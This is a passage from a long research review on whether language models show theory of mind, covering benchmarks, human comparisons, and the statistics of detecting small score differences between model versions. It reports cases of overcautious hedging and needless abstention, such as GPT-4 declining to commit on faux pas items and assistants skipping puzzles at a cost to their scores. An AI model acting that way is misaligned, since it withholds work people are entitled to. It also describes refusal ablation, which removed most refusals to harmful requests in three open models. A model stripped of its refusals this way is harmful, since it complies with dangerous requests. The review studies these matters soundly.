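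LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original faux pas test, but it didn't distinguish between the neutral ending and the one implying knowledge. It also answered that somebody had said something offensive in every story, including those where the speaker asked an innocent question. Its high score probably came from a bias that happened to match the answer key.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution may come from OpenAI's measures to stop the model inventing facts and to keep users from relying on it too much. Such training restricts what a model will assert, but it has a different purpose from training a model to refuse harmful requests. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the team had no results from a version of GPT-4 without those measures. Meta had also trained LLaMA2-70B for safety, yet that model never answered that it was unsure, so safety training doesn't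 always produce this caution. Rewording one question recovered GPT-4's entire lost score, so the model could evidently make the inference but didn't state it in response to the original wording.

### Nested beliefs

Most adults can follow about five nested mental states. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested whether models can too. The team, most of them at Google, wrote a test called MoToMQA with seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements concern mental states, from second to sixth order, and half concern facts of matching complexity. They count the reader's own thought as one order, so a simple false-belief question is second-order in their test and first-order in van Duijn and colleagues' study.

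Each of 29,259 people in the United Kingdom read one story and judged one statement in 2023. The table shows the share of statements about mental states that were judged correctly.

| Order | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 64% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 55% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Fourth | 59% | 79% | 73% | 82% |
| Fifth | 61% | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| Sixth | 57% | 71% | 93% | 82% |
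| All | 59% | 84% | 89% | 90% |

GPT-4 and people did equally well overall. Street and colleagues' statistical test found no significant difference at the sixth order, although they write that GPT-4 surpassed adults there. Each sixth-order score comes from 14 statements presented under four conditions, so the gap is 52 correct answers to 46. People did significantly better at the fifth order. Their scores fell at the fourth order, rose at the fifth and fell again at the sixth, which suggests that some statements were hard for reasons other than the number of nested mental states.

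The last column shows how often the majority of people judged a statement correctly, not how well an average person did. About 52 people judged each statement under each condition. If each of them had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But if only 45% of people judge a statement correctly, the majority gets no credit for it. An average person could therefore have scored higher or lower than the column suggests, and the table doesn't show how many individuals GPT-4 would have beaten.

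The scoring also gave GPT-4 no chance to hedge, so it couldn't detect a restriction that makes a model reluctant to answer. The researchers counted whichever of "true" and "false" the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. In Strachan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote its answers freely and lost marks for being non-committal.

Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with instruction tuning, scored 25 points higher than PaLM on theory of mind. But the gap was even larger on the factual statements, where Flan-PaLM scored 94% and PaLM scored 60%, so the 25-point gain isn't clear evidence that the extra training improved reasoning about minds. Street and colleagues write that PaLM did well on the factual statements, although guessing would have earned it 50%. A model that can barely answer questions about what happened in a story will fail questions about what the characters think, however well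 it can reason about minds.

In a preprint with the same title, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM". The published paper's abstract does not include this claim, and they warn in the paper that success on MoToMQA may not carry over to dialogue and other natural settings.

### Do high scores show theory of mind?

The dispute over what these scores mean began in early 2023. Kosinski (2023) reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70% of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Nobody had trained the model for this, and Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

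Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to Kosinski by making small changes to the stories that changed the correct answer. In one original task, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and someone who reads only the label should expect chocolate. If the bag is transparent, that person can see the popcorn and should expect it. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but failed many altered ones. A reader who tracks what the character knows should pass both versions, so the failures suggest that the model was following a familiar plot.

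Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), each task had eight stories: one with a false belief, three controls in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. Each story had two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. After these and other changes, the score of a GPT-3 model from November 2022 fell from 90% to 20%, while GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 75%. Ullman's criticism was right about the older model but applied much less to GPT-4.

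Scoring each task as all or nothing makes the difference between the two models look larger than it would on single questions. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

share of tasks solved = *p*¹⁶

If errors are independent, a model that answers each question correctly 98% of the time solves about 72% of the tasks, and one that does so 90% of the time solves about 19%. These figures are only a rough guide, because errors on similar stories are unlikely to be independent. But a model that solves a fifth of the tasks may still be answering most individual questions correctly.

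Kosinski also objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model fails. Another objection is that a model might fail the transparent-bag items because it doesn't understand transparency, even if it can reason about beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found some support for this by changing the stories one step at a time. Models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. These are still partly failures of theory of mind, which includes working out what people know from what they can see.

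A stronger reply is that people fail too. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to GPT models and to 757 people. The models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. The changes are evidently less trivial than the title of Ullman's paper implies, and a model's failure on such an item doesn't by itself distinguish it from people. People and models may still fail for different reasons. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether either group was following the familiar script or overlooking a physical fact such as transparency.

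Researchers disagree about what counts as theory of mind. Some accept human-like behaviour, while others also require a process like the one people use. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), recommends the approach scientists take with animals, which is to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations and build a case from several kinds of evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a short test is informative about people because decades of research have linked scores to social abilities in real life. Nobody has established such a link for models, so the same score may mean less for a model.

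#### Tests designed to prevent shortcuts

Other researchers have tried to make shortcuts harder to use. Natalie Shapira and colleagues named their 2023 study after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Street and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can pass theory-of-mind tests by exploiting statistical patterns, and that they pass some tests and fail others. FANToM, also from 2023, uses conversations in which a character leaves for a while and misses part of what the others say. It includes several kinds of question about the missed information, so that a single lucky answer isn't mistaken for understanding.

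ExploreToM (2024) uses a program to search for belief-tracking stories that are difficult for models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored just above chance on these stories. The scores show that models have serious weaknesses, but not how often they would fail on ordinary stories, because the search looks for the worst cases.

SimpleToM, from the same year, tests the step in the bicycle example from knowing what someone believes to predicting what they will do. It reports that models are better at inferring a mental state than at applying it. A model can therefore do well on a test that mentions beliefs explicitly and still predict behaviour poorly.

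### Results for newer models

Models have compared less well with people on larger collections of tests than on Strachan and colleagues' five. On *ToMBench* (2024), which covers eight tasks, people averaged 85.4% and the best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found across many studies that newer models scored higher than older ones but mostly still below people.

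White lies remained difficult for models in 2025. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 conversations, written with help from GPT-4o, in which someone lies to spare another person's feelings or avoid awkwardness. Some characters know the truth and others hear only the lie. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. People scored above 85% on every type of question, and all the models did substantially worse.

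Even the best model got fewer than half of the items right when it had to both recognise that a statement was false and identify the kind motive behind it. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but scored between 26% and 36%, depending on the marking method, when it had to explain the motive in its own words.

The models were reasonably good at tracking who knew what, but much worse at using that information to list the characters who could detect the lie. GPT-4o gave the right list less than 10% of the time. The gap resembles the one in SimpleToM. More reasoning did not reliably help, since R1 did better than V3 on most types of question but OpenAI's two reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o.

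*CogToM* (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of test. Forty-nine people checked the questions. The models' performance varied widely, and even the strongest had weaknesses in particular areas.

Results from games are different. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can act on what they infer about an opponent. They used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's expectations, so doing well required thinking about what the program would predict. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

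| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| People | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict the opponent's move first | 0.556 |

The scores of GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not differ significantly from people's. Adding a single step to the elicitation raised GPT-4.1's score from far below people's to about the same level, so the lower score had understated its ability.

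The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps about their opponent. GPT-5 won more than people did against all three. As the programs reasoned more steps, people's results got slightly worse and GPT-5's got better. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues cited evidence that GPT models could reason about beliefs but struggled to use that reasoning in strategic decisions. GPT-5 did not show this difficulty in these games.

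Simple false-belief stories are no longer very difficult for models, and at least one model can use its inferences to win a game. The failures that lasted into 2025 involve recognising unstated motives and working out what several characters can do with the information they have. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in these studies, and developers have since released stronger ones, so some of these gaps may already have closed.

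### What makes a comparison with people fair?

People and models should be tested on the same items under the same conditions, but few studies fully do this. Kosinski's comparison with six-year-olds relies on an analysis of 178 earlier studies, in which children read or heard different stories and were usually scored more leniently. GPT-4 had to answer 16 questions correctly to earn credit for one task, so the comparison probably understates how well it did.

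Sohail and colleagues' games favoured the models. People had three or four seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models' prompts listed the earlier moves and set no time limit. The researchers also replaced rock, paper and scissors with arbitrary letters for the models, because models are biased towards certain moves in the familiar game. GPT-5's victory shows that it plays well, but people might have played better with a written record and more time.

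The choice of participants can raise or lower the human score. In Liu and colleagues' human baseline, nine annotators and three graduate students answered questions on 15 of the 100 conversations. A small, careful group like this shows how well people can do when they concentrate, but it is a poor guide to how the public would do. The question format also differed. When asked whether a statement was true, these people answered yes or no, while the researchers report the models' scores on a multiple-choice version.

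Large online samples have the opposite problem, because some participants don't pay attention. Suppose a group would score 95% on true-or-false questions if everyone read the story, but one person in ten answers at random:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

If careless participants pull the human average below 92%, a model that scores 92% would appear to beat people, although it does worse than anyone who is trying. Street and colleagues kept the story on screen for at least 60 seconds and asked participants to explain their answers, so that they could discard nonsense. Strachan and colleagues removed 13 people, including some who seemed to have used a language model to write their answers. If researchers miss such cases, they are partly comparing models with other models.

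Stories also need to be new to the model. Street and colleagues at first kept MoToMQA out of their paper so that developers wouldn't accidentally train on it. The published version includes the test, so a high score from a later model will be harder to interpret, because that model may have trained on the stories.

Scoring must treat caution the same way in people and models, or a difference in willingness to guess can look like a difference in understanding. If people have to choose between two answers, models should too. If both can answer "unsure", researchers should report how often each did, as Strachan and colleagues did in their follow-up.

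People's average score alone doesn't show how unusual a model's score would be for a person. Suppose people average 80% on a test and a model scores 85%. If people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model beats about 69% of them. If the standard deviation is only three points, it beats about 95%. Repeated runs of one model don't measure how much people differ, because they are more like one person taking the test many times. In Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, people differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did, and some will have played far better than the human average that GPT-5 matched.

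## Do restrictions lower theory-of-mind scores?

Researchers have not found that restrictions lower theory-of-mind scores, but they have tested few models. In the most direct experiment, suppressing refusal made three small models much more likely to say that they, other chatbots and animals have minds, while their theory-of-mind scores hardly changed. The results don't rule out an effect of a few points, and the method can't detect whether safety training has destroyed any abilities.

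### Why theory of mind might suffer

Developers train models not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced models' denials of consciousness and feelings through the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish the training text. The stock denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small set of example conversations used to train the models to act as assistants. DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured such denials in 115 models from more than 25 providers.

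This training could impair a model's reasoning about other minds if the model uses the same internal processes to describe its own. People seem to do this to some extent. *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing* (Tan, Daitch and colleagues, 2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of 16 epilepsy patients as they judged statements such as "I am honest" and "My neighbor is honest", and found that both kinds of judgement activated nearly identical sites. But *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* (2026), which pooled data from 390 people, found patterns of activity that reliably distinguish thinking about oneself from thinking about others.

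Theory of mind is even more weakly linked to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing minds in animals, objects and machines. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, gave 311 people in the United Kingdom a questionnaire about anthropomorphism and a false-belief test. Scores on one did not predict scores on the other. However, people who saw more of a mind in a cartoon's characters felt better able to understand and predict them, so anthropomorphism and theory of mind may overlap in particular situations. A model could therefore stop attributing minds to machines without getting worse at reasoning about people.

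As with other reasoning tests, a restriction could lower a theory-of-mind score by making the model worse at inferring the answer or by stopping it from stating the answer it inferred. The latter seems to have happened with GPT-4 on the faux pas test.

### Attributing minds after refusal ablation

In March 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues tested whether restrictions lower theory-of-mind scores in their paper *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*. The same team, most of them at Google, published an expanded version in July, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. Both compare three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with refusal-ablated copies. The ablation removed most refusals, raising the share of responses to a set of harmful requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe from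 2–3% to 82–83%.

The team asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. The questions included "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" and "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" Five more questions asked whether the model itself was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. Each model answered every question 100 times. For comparison, in 2023, 500 people in the United States had answered the questions about animals, nature, technology and chatbots. The table gives the average ratings from the July version.

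| What the question was about | Models as released | Refusal-ablated models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | Not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | Not asked |

Every rise is statistically significant except the one for humans. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses the attribution of minds to anything that isn't human. The title of the July version adds that reversing this "restores human beliefs", but that fits only one of the four categories that people rated, animals, where ablation brought the models' ratings much closer to people's. For chatbots, technology and the rest of nature, the released models' ratings were already within 0.2 points of people's, and ablation left them about 1.8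 to 2 points too high.

The ratings may have risen partly because the ablated models had become more likely to agree with whatever a question suggested. They also gave higher ratings to the existence of vampires, witches and werewolves, and earlier experiments found that ablated models accept more common misconceptions and make more optimistic forecasts. The questionnaire that Hortensius and colleagues used includes 15 control items on traits unrelated to minds, such as how lethargic the average camera is. If an ablated model also rated cameras as more lethargic, its higher ratings for consciousness would be weak evidence of what safety training had suppressed.

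### What happened to theory-of-mind scores

The team tested theory of mind with MoToMQA, the true-or-false test of nested beliefs, and with HI-ToM, in which characters move objects and tell one another, sometimes privately, where the objects are. In March they also used SimpleToM, in which a model predicts what a character will do. MMLU and the factual half of MoToMQA measured more general ability. The table shows how ablation changed the three models' average score, in percentage points. A positive number means the models scored higher without the refusal signal, as they would if it had been lowering their scores.

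| Test | Questions | March, reasoning in writing first | March, answering directly | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | 70 | +2.4 | −3.3 | −1.4 |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.2 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 | +0.3 | – |
| MoToMQA, facts | 70 | +3.8 | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| MMLU | 300 | +2.1 | +1.6 | 0.0 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, so chance could explain each of them. That doesn't mean that ablation had no effect. A 95% confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of true changes that are reasonably compatible with the data. The July version prints these intervals. For March, they can be worked out approximately from the change *d* and its p-value:

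interval ≈ *d* ± 1.96 × |*d*| / *z*

Here *z* is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the p-value. The March change on MoToMQA was +2.38 points (p = .485), which gives a *z* of about 0.70, a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval of 2.4 ± 6.7.

| Test | Version | Change | p | 95% interval | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | March | +2.38 | .485 | −4 to +9 | 5 more out of 210 |
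| HI-ToM | March | −4.17 | .063 | −9 to 0 | 25 fewer out of 600 |
| MoToMQA | July | −1.43 | .539 | −6 to +3 | 3 fewer out of 210 |
| HI-ToM | July | +0.17 | .866 | −2 to +2 | 1 more out of 600 |

(The standard errors in the March tables are slightly larger than the p-values imply, and would widen the March intervals by less than a point at each end.)

The March result on MoToMQA is very weak evidence either way. It is compatible with anything from a four-point loss to a nine-point gain from removing the refusal signal, and the gap between Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 on the same test is only five points. The March result on HI-ToM practically rules out a gain but is compatible with a loss of up to nine points. A loss would mean that the models reasoned worse after the refusal signal was removed, which is the opposite of what the popular belief about restrictions predicts.

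The July data are consistent with a gain of at most about three points on MoToMQA and two on HI-ToM. These are the best figures available, and they suggest the refusal signal is unlikely to lower these models' scores by much.

#### Why the estimates moved

The July figures come from the same models and tests as the March figures, so they are not an independent repetition of the experiment. The way the models answered seems to have changed. In March they reasoned in writing before answering, except in a separate analysis where they answered directly. The July methods section also describes written reasoning, but according to a note to the results table, the researchers used none and scored each option by the probability the model gave it. On both theory-of-mind tests, the July changes have the same sign as the March results for direct answers and the opposite sign from the March results with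 reasoning.

The width of the intervals fits this explanation. If ablation changes *m* of *N* answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error is roughly 100√*m* / *N* percentage points. For HI-ToM, the March interval implies that about 180 of the 600 answers changed, and the July interval implies about 35. A model's written reasoning can differ from run to run, so some of the 180 would probably have changed without ablation.

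The July result therefore doesn't settle whether ablation lowers HI-ToM scores when models reason in writing. A drop would fit the larger losses that refusal ablation caused in models that reason at length. But the March HI-ToM result could be chance, because Kim and colleagues ran many comparisons and the result was far from significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Results also varied between models in ways the averages don't show. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama got six fewer of the 70 MoToMQA questions right after ablation, while the smaller Gemma got seven more and the larger one four more. On the factual half of the test, Llama got 12 more right. Changes of this size are weak evidence because there are so few questions.

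Both scoring methods test whether a model makes the inference more than whether it will state it. The models had to choose from fixed options that did not include "unsure", and in March the released models gave a valid response 99.3% of the time.

### What the models' activations show

Kim and colleagues also looked inside Llama-3-8B for signs that instruction tuning had tied theory of mind to refusal. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, a list of several thousand numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The researchers recorded the activations for refusals of harmful requests and for compliant responses to the same requests. They averaged each set and subtracted the compliant average from the refusal average, which gave the direction from a typical compliant response to a typical refusal. Refusal ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along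 a direction of this kind.

They found three more directions in the same way. One separates statements that robots, animals and so on have minds from statements that they don't, another separates affirmations of the model's own consciousness from denials, and the third separates right from wrong answers to MoToMQA questions. The angle θ between two directions *u* and *v* comes from their dot product and lengths:

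cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

When two directions are at 90°, the cosine of the angle is zero and moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. At larger angles, moving forwards along one also means moving partly backwards along the other. At 110°, for example, the cosine is −0.34, so moving 10 units towards attributing minds also moves about 3.4 units away from refusing. The table gives the angle to the refusal direction, averaged over Llama's 32 layers.

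| Direction | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing minds to non-human things | 100° | 110° |
| Affirming its own consciousness | 94° | 100° |
| Answering MoToMQA correctly | 86° | 86° |

After instruction tuning, the activations for saying that a robot has a mind looked more like those for complying with a harmful request. The direction for correct theory-of-mind answers did not shift. When the researchers asked about the same subjects' physical traits, such as a robot's durability, the angle did not change significantly, so the shift doesn't come merely from mentioning robots.

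The contrast is weaker evidence about ability than the paper suggests when it calls social reasoning "geometrically independent". The angle between two directions doesn't measure how well a model performs, so instruction tuning could make a model worse at theory of mind without changing the angle between the social reasoning and refusal directions. The social reasoning direction may also have little to do with minds, since it separates right answers from wrong ones and might do the same for questions about geography. And *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that changing a model along one direction can affect another at a right angle to it.

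The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat the 32 layers as separate observations, although each layer builds on the one before. In the March version, a further control with different subjects and no mention of minds moved significantly in the opposite direction, about two-thirds as far as mind attribution did. Instruction tuning evidently shifts directions for harmless topics too.

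Other work suggests that a model's statements about itself are linked to its other answers. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt found that suppressing certain internal features sharply increased a model's reports of experience. The same features also affected how accurately the model answered factual questions.

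#### Making the models claim consciousness

If training a model to deny consciousness weakens its theory of mind, making it affirm consciousness might improve its scores. In July Kim and colleagues tried this by steering the models, which means adding the consciousness direction to their activations as they ran. The models' average ratings of themselves, chatbots, technology and the rest of nature rose to about 7 out of 10, and those of animals rose to 7.5, while humans got 7.1. The steered models rated a person and a television set almost the same, which again looks more like general agreement than a recovered belief about minds.

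Steering lowered the HI-ToM score by 6.8 points (95% interval −10.1 to −3.5), or 41 fewer right answers out of 600. This drop is highly statistically significant. The MoToMQA score fell by 4.3 points, which could be chance. The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claim that the changes occurred "without impairing Theory of Mind capabilities".

The drop doesn't show that claiming to be conscious makes a model worse at reasoning about others, because the steering probably did some general damage. The researchers chose a steering strength that would lower each model's MMLU score by no more than four points, and the scores fell by 2.1 points on average. Steering along a random direction at the same strength would show how large the general damage is. Steering can also raise theory-of-mind scores. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) added a different direction to Gemma-3-4B,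 and its accuracy on 1,000 belief scenarios rose from 32.5% to 46.7%.

### Does ablation remove the relevant restriction?

Kim and colleagues write that safety training leaves social reasoning "largely intact". That goes beyond what their experiment could test, because ablation can't restore anything that the training overwrote.

Ablation may also miss the most relevant training. The researchers found the refusal direction using 260 harmful instructions, mostly about topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. Only six treated the model as at all human-like, which the researchers take as evidence that training against malicious use suppresses talk of minds as a side effect. But a model can also learn to deny consciousness from example conversations, as OLMo 2 did, and that denial may not depend on the refusal direction.

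In July, ablation removed most of Gemma-2-9B's refusals but raised its average rating of its own consciousness only from 0.00 to 0.15. (In March, with written reasoning, the rating rose by about two points.) The smaller Gemma's rating rose from 1.88 to 7.56. Because the July ablation hardly changed the denial of consciousness in Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three models, we can't use that model's unchanged theory-of-mind scores to judge whether the denial lowers them.

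*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In Gemma-2-9B, they found partly separate directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself. Suppressing features linked to one kind of refusal mostly left the other in place. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they used only a few dozen prompts and their questions about the model concerned its hidden instructions rather than consciousness.

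All three models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. As released, they answered only 40.5% of HI-ToM questions correctly, so they had less skill to lose than a current commercial model. Developers' methods for training models to deny consciousness may also have changed since.

### Signs of an effect elsewhere

The most direct support for the popular belief is a remark in the July version. Kim and colleagues write that at the start of the study, all the models they investigated did worse on theory-of-mind tasks "when claims of self-consciousness were suppressed", and that this changed with each new release. They call the improvement an apparent engineering accomplishment. They don't name the earlier models or give their scores.

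The remark deserves some weight, because the team ran the tests and had no obvious reason to volunteer a result that complicates their conclusion. But nobody can check it without the data. It also seems to describe a different experiment, since suppressing a model's claims of consciousness is the reverse of what the published experiments did. That suppression could have damaged the models in the same way that steering lowered HI-ToM scores. If the team released the figures, they would be the best evidence yet that this kind of restriction once lowered theory-of-mind scores.

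A larger comparison, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), found no clear drop in scores from instruction tuning as a whole. The researchers gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one character moves an object that another has put away. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible places. This method suits base models because they only have to continue a text, and it prevents any model from refusing or hedging.

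Larger models did better, gaining about eight points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but instruction tuning made no significant difference. Base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B shared the top score of 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. The models averaged only 56.4%, and guessing would earn about 50%, so many had little ability for training to damage. Gains from the rest of instruction tuning could also hide a loss from safety training.

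The sample included the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which anyone can download. Yet Kim and colleagues say they examined only Llama's activations because they lacked the base versions of the Gemma models. Repeating the analysis of angles on this base model would be a simple check.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) offers indirect evidence that safety training weakens theory of mind. It reports that safety-trained models write less convincing villains and morally ambiguous characters. Playing a manipulative character well requires some understanding of what the victim believes, so a failure could reflect weaker theory of mind. It could equally mean that the model can predict what a manipulator would say but has been trained not to write it. Asking the same model to predict the villain's next move, rather than speak as the villain, would help distinguish these explanations.

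## Why is a difference between two versions hard to measure?

If restrictions lower the reasoning scores of today's commercial models, they probably do so by only a few points. Many other things, including chance, can change a score by that much. A tester can also change the result by marking unanswered questions differently or giving the model more time to think, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

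### Chance

Suppose a restriction really does lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%, and a researcher gives each version its own set of 200 questions. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two scores varies by luck, is about

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.04

or four points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant only if it is nearly twice the standard error, which here means about eight points. The researcher has roughly a 7% chance of seeing a loss that large. More than nine times out of ten, the result will be "no significant difference", although there is one.

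Kim and colleagues' March result on nested beliefs had the same weakness, since it was compatible with both no effect and a gain of nine points.

To show that two versions perform about equally well, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance a margin below which a difference is too small to matter, then assumes that the versions differ by at least that margin and looks for evidence against this assumption. The evidence is strong enough if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end serves as a separate test with a 5% risk of error. The table shows four possible results with a margin of two points.

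| 90% interval for the loss, in points | Significantly different from zero? | Inside the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to +8 | No | No | Too little data to say |
| −1.0 to +1.4 | No | Yes | Any loss is too small to matter |
| +0.3 to +1.7 | Yes | Yes | There is a loss, but it is too small to matter |
| +2.5 to +5.5 | Yes | No | The loss is larger than the margin |

#### How many questions a test needs

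Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the versions answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

questions, where *p* is the accuracy and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a two-point change at 80% accuracy,

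*n* = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0004 ≈ 6,300 questions per version

Giving both versions the same questions is much more efficient, because hard questions then lower both scores equally. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up a share *D* of the test, then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

When *D* is 10%, this comes to about 2,000 questions. A typical result would be 120 questions that only the less restricted version got right and 80 that only the restricted version got right. If the versions are equally good, an equivalence test with a two-point margin needs slightly more questions, about 2,100.

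Many popular tests have far too few questions to measure a small difference between two versions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. MATH-500 has 500 questions, and if one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, it can reliably detect a loss of about four points. Detecting a one-point loss takes four times as many questions as detecting a two-point loss.

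Repeating a short test averages out a model's own randomness, but ten runs of 200 questions still cover only 200 questions, and those may happen to suit one version. Using several different tests makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who compares two equally good versions on ten independent tests has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Chance also affects safety training itself. The same recipe for short refusals lowered s1.1-32B's score by 30.9 points when one team used it and by about 16.5 when another did. A larger test would measure each of those two models more precisely, but estimating the recipe's average effect requires several training runs.

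### Caution

Two hypothetical versions of a model have the same knowledge, but one is more cautious. On a test of 100 questions, the less cautious version answers 90 and gets 70 right. The more cautious version declines 20 of those 90, and the other version's guesses on those 20 are right half the time.

| | Bolder version | More cautious version | Which scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 70, 20, 10 | 60, 10, 30 | – |
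| Abstentions count as wrong | 70% | 60% | Bolder |
| Abstentions are neutral (right minus wrong) | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Abstentions are left out | 78% | 86% | More cautious |

The marking rule alone decides which version looks better. It also determines when a model should answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points and an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average

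*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

by answering. That is positive when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The bolder version's 20 extra guesses were right exactly half the time, so they gained nothing under the neutral rule.

The marking rule also affects how Claude Mythos 5.1 compares with Mythos 5. Anthropic tested both models without web access on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Anthropic subtracted each model's share of wrong answers from its share of right ones. Mythos 5.1's net score was 0.57, lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. If abstentions counted as wrong, Mythos 5.1 would rank above Mythos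 5 because it gave more right answers. If the marker left abstentions out, it would rank below because a smaller share of its attempted answers were right.

Informal experiments with popular chatbots suggest that trained assistants sometimes abstain even when abstaining can only lower their score. The experimenter gave each model 20 very hard mathematics puzzles, with one point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one. When offered ten "lifelines", each letting the model skip a puzzle for zero points, most assistants used two or three. Without the offer, they attempted every puzzle. A base version of Llama never skipped a puzzle.

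If a model has a 10% chance of solving each puzzle it skips, skipping three lowers its expected score by 0.3 points out of 20, or 1.5 percentage points. That is about the size of the effects researchers are trying to detect. But the experiments are weak evidence that training caused the skipping, because they included only one base model, which may not have understood the offer, and the assistants may have assumed that wrong answers would be penalized.

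### Was ChatGPT getting worse?

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 began with a test made up entirely of prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the model's usual answer had changed from "prime" to "composite", which accounted for the drop in its accuracy without any loss of skill. A revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

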